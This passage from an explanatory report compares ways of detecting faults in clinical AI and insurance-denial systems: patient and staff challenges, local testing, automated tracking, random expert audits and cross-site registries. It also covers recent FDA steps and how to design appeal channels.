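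The data showed where and when the surge happened, and staff explained why. The change in mask rules was one reason, but bedside nurses also felt that checking isolation precautions was outside their job, and many of them were new. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators. They used reporting tools already built into the record system, at no extra cost, but the work took a few months and the time of dozens of staff.

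Mayo's method would probably miss a silent failure because it concentrated on the alerts that staff overrode most, and an alert that never appeared would have no overrides. Tracking in general compares a tool with its own past, so a fault present from the first day looks normal.

Small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Staff who saw 0.66 would have to decide whether the model was failing or the figure had dipped by chance.

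### Expert review of a random sample

Experts can also check a random sample of outputs, including those nobody questioned and those for patients the tool did not flag. This lets them estimate how often the tool is wrong overall, which they cannot do from complaints. Reviewers should reach their own conclusion before they see the tool's, to limit automation bias.

The inspector general's 2022 study of insurance denials worked roughly this way, but there seems to be no published random audit of a hospital AI tool's live outputs from 2025 or 2026. The closest test of a recent model is *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, in which researchers gave GPT-5.1 Thinking 70 written cases. Its accuracy was 78.6% at first and 95.7% with a prompt that kept it closer to the official definitions. The researchers recommend periodic audits, partly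 because performance may drift, and caution that written cases are simpler than real records.

The main drawback of audits is the expert time they take. In the invented example of 50 hospitals, one of which has four times the usual error rate, reviewers would have to check about 195 randomly chosen uses at each hospital to have an even chance of detecting the failure, with the same limit on false alarms as before. That is 9,750 reviews, or about 1,600 hours at ten minutes each. If they finished within the first month, the failing hospital would have had about 40 errors. An analyst relying on staff reports would need five months to have the same chance, and by then the hospital would have had about 200 errors.

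This assumes that reviewers recognise every error, which they won't if the patient's record is wrong. Random samples are also poor at finding harm to small groups. If a fault affects one patient in 200, a sample of 195 will probably include at most one such patient. Reviewers can sample more people from a group, but only if they already suspect that the group matters.

### Registries that compare sites

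A hospital whose tool has worked badly from the start can still discover this by comparing its results with those of other hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for such comparisons. Fornell reports in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the registry collects the AI's results, anonymised radiology reports and data about the images. It can also collect patients' demographic details. The College says each site can follow its own results over time and compare them with national figures from sites that use the same or similar products.

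Suppose software that detects brain bleeds disagrees with radiologists in 4% of scans nationally but 12% at one hospital. The hospital would know to investigate, and might find that its scanner or its patients are unusual. Changes over time matter too, because departments replace scanners and alter how they take images, as Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* points out.

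The American College of Radiology (2026) reports that in 2026 it approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI and published the registry's technical framework. There seem to be no published findings from participating sites and no public figure for what a site spends. The registry's design is promising, but outsiders cannot yet judge how many failures it finds.

A registry that relies on radiologists' reports will miss errors that the radiologist shares. If the AI and the radiologist both overlook a small bleed, they agree and the site looks accurate. A fault at every site will also affect the national figures, so comparing a site with them may not reveal it. The hospitals that join may also be those that already monitor their tools well.

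### What the FDA has done since 2025

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real-world use. It does not seem to have followed this with a general duty to monitor. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for more comments on monitoring and other subjects.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients might get useful devices sooner, but weak monitoring would then be more dangerous. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model their product uses, because another company may change it.

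The discussion paper is not even draft guidance and sets no current expectations (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). It drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). In October, the FDA included AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

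Hospitals face few outside requirements to monitor AI. In June 2026, the Joint Commission introduced an AI certification that covers monitoring, but it is voluntary (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*).

### Which method suits which failure

No study seems to have tried all these methods on the same set of faults, so the table is a judgement based on how each method works and on the cases described earlier.

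| Failure | Challenges | Local test before use | Automated tracking | Random expert review | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | Good, if people report it | Good, if the error already exists | Only if it changes the figures | Good, if it is common | Only if it is common |
| Silent failure | Poor | Good, if the test includes unflagged patients | Good if alerts stop, poor if they never started | Good, if the sample includes unflagged patients | Good, if clinicians catch what the AI missed |
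| Stable fault from the start | Poor, unless the output looks absurd | Good | Poor | Good | Good, if other sites don't share it |
| Sudden change | Good, if staff can see it | None | Good | Slow | Depends on how often sites send data |
| Harm to a small group | Occasionally very good | Poor, unless testers check the group separately | Poor, unless staff track the group separately | Poor | Better, because it pools patients |

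Local tests and tracking complement each other especially well because tests can find faults present at launch and tracking can find later changes. A hospital that can make only one addition to its complaints system should probably choose a local test with a silent trial, because complaints already reveal many of the sudden, visible faults but are very poor at revealing a tool that has never worked properly at that hospital.

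Random review would be more valuable for an insurer's denials. Patients can see a denial, so the main problem is that most people don't appeal.

### What a complaint can add

People can complain about anything, but a monitoring system measures only what someone chose in advance. Bill Curry, the Oklahoma farmer, gave up his back injections because of extra trips and forms, and monitoring WISeR's decision times or denial rates would not have recorded this as harm. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork, found that good average quality could occur alongside serious errors and a lot of checking work. A dashboard of average quality would not show the errors or the checking work, but the staff who do the checking know about both.

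Patients can also correct the information that monitors treat as true. An expert reviewer might accept the false smoking history in the earlier example, and the patient may be the only person who knows it's wrong.

A complaint can also explain a fault that data can at best locate, as the Boston comment about eye drops did.

Finally, people can use complaints to dispute a system's goal. The patient group that objected to the liver score's five-year limit did not need to find an error in the calculation. Checks on how accurately the score predicted five-year survival could have shown excellent results while younger patients kept waiting.

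Hospitals can combine evidence from challenges and monitoring. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye care, recommends monitoring patterns of override together with changes in equipment, patients and subgroup performance. If overrides rise on a ward just after the AI's inputs there change, the two facts together give the hospital a much better lead than either would alone.

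### What rights to challenge are for

Yu treats patients' ability to question AI as a potential safety mechanism, alongside technical performance and human oversight. The cases give this view some support. Patients noticed Arkansas's cuts immediately, and a patient group predicted the liver score's effect on younger people three years before launch.

Critics object that relying on challenges makes ill or busy people do the work of the companies that sell the system and the hospitals that use it. A man who has just learned he has cancer is badly placed to inspect software, and so is a nurse at the end of a night shift. A hospital might also treat its complaints form as a substitute for tests it should have paid for. Yu partly agrees, noting that people with the same formal rights differ in their ability to use them, and that those who could benefit most may be least able to. Yu also considers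 it an empirical question whether such safeguards protect patients.

The evidence on reporting supports the critics, since most insurance denials go unappealed and hospital staff report only a small share of errors. This is a reason not to rely on challenges to find faults, but patients can still be allowed to make them. They lose nothing by having a right to object if someone else is also looking for faults.

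Others value challenge rights for reasons that have little to do with finding faults. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge power partly by whether those who hold it follow recognised rules, give understandable reasons and offer a credible review of their decisions. Even an accurate system may fail on these points. Abiri writes about AI in general, but the argument fits Sarah Meredith's experience. The NHS staff who told her she wouldn't understand the liver score treated her badly, whether or not the score was good.

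Abiri draws on Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they have had a say and received an explanation. But people may also accept decisions they shouldn't for the same reasons. Abiri cites a study in China in which legal form alone made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate. A courteous appeals process could likewise leave patients content with a faulty system. Abiri recognises this danger of "legitimacy-washing" and wants remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcome.

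The disagreement matters most when a channel for challenging AI decisions reveals no faults that monitoring missed. Suppose that is still true after five years. The hospital should close the channel and spend the money on audits if safety was its only purpose, but keep it if patients are owed a hearing. Fair treatment seems the firmer basis for the right to challenge a decision, because it doesn't depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured. The hospital should still learn what it can from complaints, but it shouldn't rely on them as its safety system.

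### Designing a channel that finds more faults

Automatic independent review saves patients from having to request it. Medicare Advantage's version may encourage insurers to reverse weak denials, but it starts only after someone has appealed, so it doesn't help people who never appeal. For urgent care, the payer could send every denial to an independent reviewer immediately. This would cost more, and the reviewer would need enough time to read each case properly.

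Reviewing a sample of unchallenged decisions has the best supporting evidence, because the inspector general's sample produced an estimate that counting appeals could not. Even a few dozen cases a month would help an insurer or hospital check whether a lack of challenges means people are satisfied. The sample should include extra cases from groups that seldom complain, such as patients who need an interpreter, and the estimate of the overall error rate should adjust for those extra cases.

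A duty to reply would require the organisation to address the objection by a deadline. Abiri supports published timelines and, for proposals to change a system's rules, a duty to respond. There is fairly good evidence that explanations help people accept decisions. There is much less evidence that replies expose faults or, judging by complaints to the federal consumer bureau, that they lead to enforcement. It would be more useful to require the organisation to say whether it had looked for the same problem in other patients.

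A public register could list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the system. Abiri proposes something similar, with public rules and a change log in one predictable place. No one seems to have tested such a register for clinical AI. To avoid the gaps in the FDA's database, it would need to include the software version, a code for each site and the number of decisions. It should also record what the organisation did about each problem because, as Abiri notes, disclosing failures without any route to improvement can reduce trust.

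Cases such as Michigan's paused sepsis alerts support notifying other sites of a fault, though the support does not come from experiments. Developers could warn their customers as soon as they confirm a fault at one site, even if the cause was a local connection and the product needs no repair. Hospitals would come to ignore warnings if they received too many, as clinicians do with alerts, so the warnings should be specific. A developer that knows which blood analysers its customers use could send the lactate warning only to hospitals with the affected model.
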